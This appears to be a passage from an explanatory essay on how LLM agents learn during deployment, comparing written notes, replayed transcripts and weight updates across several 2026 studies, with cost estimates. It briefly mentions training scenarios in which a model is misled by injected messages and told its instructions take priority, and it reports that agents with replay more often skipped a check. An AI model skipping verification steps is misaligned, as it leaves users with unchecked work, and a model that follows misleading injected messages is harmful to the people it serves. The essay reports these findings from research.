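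It is harder to explain why SDPO was the best method in one study and useless by itself in the other. Fallah and colleagues reused each attempt for up to 50 updates and chose each method's settings by hand, so their version had more opportunity to learn. Their feedback may also have been more useful. After a failure, the teacher was told that the message had been an attempt to mislead it and that its own instructions took priority, which is good advice in every scenario, whereas the feedback on a failed bug fix includes only the number of tests that passed.

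Fallah and colleagues' set-up is closer to a real deployment in one respect, because they used only methods that can learn from a single attempt at a task. GRPO needs to compare several attempts at the same task, and a deployed agent can't ask a customer to have the same conversation 16 times. Training ran alongside the scenarios on separate processors and didn't delay the agent, since a training step took 5 to 10 seconds and a scenario took 30 to 60.

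However, training was easily destabilized. One of the standard methods improved as it reused old attempts for more updates, up to 25, but collapsed at 50. Fallah and colleagues found that their trained models forgot less about earlier scenarios than the model with feedback in context did, but neither they nor Mirtaheri and colleagues tested whether training had damaged the model's general abilities.

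### Is there a ceiling on learning from context?

Some people think these comparisons miss the main problem, that a context can supply information but little new understanding. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail on any tricky question that the textbooks don't answer directly.

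The argument depends on the fact that a language model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers before it. Ideas in linear algebra also build on each other. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. If a chain of new ideas needs more steps than the layers allow, the model can't follow it. Byrnes argues that reasoning in writing doesn't help, because for each new token the model has to make sense of the textbooks and its own reasoning again "with fresh eyes". A student who rereads her notes after a month can understand them because she has changed in the meantime.

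Commenters on the essay replied that written reasoning gets around the limit. They argued that a model that has worked out what a matrix is can write an explanation suited to itself and build on it in the next step. They also argued that reinforcement learning could train models to write such explanations and to notice when one isn't working. Byrnes answered that the explanation is just more text for the model to read, like another page of the textbook. Nobody has run the experiment, so the disagreement remains open.

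Even if Byrnes is right, most of the gains in the earlier experiments would hold, because they came from learning new facts rather than new concepts. For example, an agent that learns that electronics prices are in cents already knows what prices and cents are. Few companies have anything as unfamiliar as linear algebra would be to someone who had never studied it.

The hard cases in between are workplaces with many peculiar systems that depend on one another. Byrnes cites private codebases as a place where language models often fail, and *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* similarly argues for weight updates because models handle a lot of interrelated complexity in their context badly. The xarray tasks can't settle this because the library is public, so the model had probably learned about it in training. *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge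 from a supplied text, is more relevant. In February, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. A ceiling on what models can learn from context is only one possible reason for the low score, and much stronger models have come out since.

The size of the context window also limits how much experience an agent can keep in view. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, so eight months would take about 10 billion. If text and audio are enough, several months might fit in 40 million. But an agent doesn't need to keep all of this in context. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay that expects notes to replace weight updates for most practical purposes, assumes that an agent always keeps a few short notes in context and looks up longer documents when it needs them. If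 the agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of short notes per task, 500,000 tokens set aside for these notes would fill in 50 days. The essay suggests that by then a new model may be available that has a longer context and can condense the notes.

### The practical case for text

Letta, a company that builds agent memory, argues that storing what an agent learns as text is better than updating its weights, for reasons that have little to do with how much the agent can learn. People can read the text to see what the agent has learned, move it to a different model, or restore an earlier version if the current one is worse. A provider that trains the weights has to decide whose experience to use. Training one model on several customers' data may leak private information, and training a separate model for each customer takes more work.

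Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. Letta says that models are too large to save a copy after every update, but an adapter is much smaller than the model, and Fallah and colleagues saved one after each group of scenarios. A company can go back to an earlier adapter almost as easily as to an earlier file. However, removing one false lesson and keeping the rest is hard with an adapter and simple with a list of notes. Being able to read a note also offers less protection than it seems to, because Liang and colleagues found that a note's wording didn't reliably predict how much harm it would do.

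The clearest advantage of text is that it can be transferred to another model. In Continual-ARC, programs saved by one model were useful to a different model, whereas an adapter works only with the model it was trained with.

Letta expects future agents to keep new lessons in text and established ones in weights, because a model trained on a lesson doesn't have to read it before each use. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, propose a similar division, in which the context adapts quickly to the task and the weights change slowly. They say that context alone typically can't match the gains from training. Mirtaheri and colleagues found the reverse for a small model on short sequences of related tasks.

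### Training a model to learn from experience

Training can also happen before deployment. *MetaExp* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model once to learn from experience, then froze its weights.

They built 1,000 families of five tasks. In half the families, the tasks share a set of unfamiliar tools but use different data. In the other half, they share a hidden procedure, but the tools and the subject change. An agent can therefore learn something from an early task that helps with later ones without revealing their solutions. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, worked through the families and updated a folder of written skills after each task. The researchers added some tasks from other families so that it would also have to ignore skills that didn't apply. They then trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a much larger relative of the model in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study, to imitate GLM-5.2's behavior,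 and discarded the skills.

Ideally, only the ability to write and use skills remained. To test this ability, the researchers gave the trained model an empty folder and up to 40 practice tasks from a new benchmark, then scored it on different tasks from the same benchmark. On spreadsheet tasks, the trained model's success rate rose from 65.0% to 73.5% with practice, while the original model's fell from 68.9% to 66.7%. On tasks that involved several business applications, the trained model's rate rose from 14.5% to 29.3%, a gain about twice as large as the original model's.

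The trained model gained 8.5 points on spreadsheet tasks from experience, but training had lowered its score without experience, so it finished 4.6 points above the original model's starting score. GLM-5.2 gained only about one point from experience but scored 89.4%, so a company that just wants its spreadsheets done would choose it.

The training also did not help everywhere. On long professional tasks, the model's average rose only from 12.2% to 14.0%. It improved in law and management consulting but lost 2.5 points in investment banking, where the original model gained 3.7 points. Some of the skills it derived from particular cases were too broad and interfered with solutions that would otherwise have been correct.

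Still, the model seems to have learned something general. When Li, Shen and colleagues removed finance, programming and other software tasks from the training, practice on spreadsheets still added 9.3 points. The model also got better at using skills written by human experts, and its average score on a benchmark of such tasks rose from 33.3% to 41.4%. This may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 often left its notes unopened, while later Claude models read them without being told. An agent with fixed weights can learn while deployed, but how well it learns depends partly on what its developer trained it to do.

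*Learning in a world of notes* (2026), from the AI memory company Engram, describes a narrower version that trains a model in the workplace where it will be used. Engram gave models a fixed set of notes about a simulated law firm, a simulated retailer's data or Engram's own internal documents. It used GRPO to train them on questions about each workplace, then tested them on other questions. Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points compared with the same model using the same notes without training. A trained model still did better than an untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes. It had apparently learned how to use the notes, such as when to go back to the original documents, and not just what they contained.

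### Whether reading one's notes is intuition

Searching a folder and reading a file fit Simon's description of intuition only loosely, since a fire commander does neither. Replay is closer to recognition because the old transcripts are already in the context, and the agent can act on them without searching.

Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents with replay acted faster and looked things up less often, as practised people do, and were also more likely to skip a check. Those with GRPO alone looked things up about as often as the stateless agent. The change that most resembled habit therefore came from replayed text, although updating the weights seems closer to what practice does in the brain.

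Whether text can capture the lesson at all matters more for performance than the label does. Transcripts can preserve some of what written notes miss, because they record what the agent did even when nobody can explain why it worked. In the rule-following task, transcripts may not have been enough.

Fixed and updated weights differ most clearly in speed and cost. An agent with replay may have to process 76,000 extra tokens on every task. Providers can reduce the cost by storing the processed form of text that doesn't change, and the agent offsets some of it by taking fewer turns. Mirtaheri and colleagues counted turns but didn't measure the total cost. A trained adapter needs no extra text, but training it costs money upfront.

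In Continual-ARC, training the small model cost about $1,250 and worked about as well on familiar puzzles as putting the saved files in its prompt. If reading the files added one cent to each task, the training would pay for itself after 125,000 tasks, or about four months at 1,000 tasks a day. A company that switched to a new model after three months would lose money on the training and have to train again, while the files would still work. Training can pay for itself sooner when it lets a cheap model do an expensive model's job. Engram reports that its trained models cost less per question than leading models of similar accuracy, and that the saving covers the cost of training within days.
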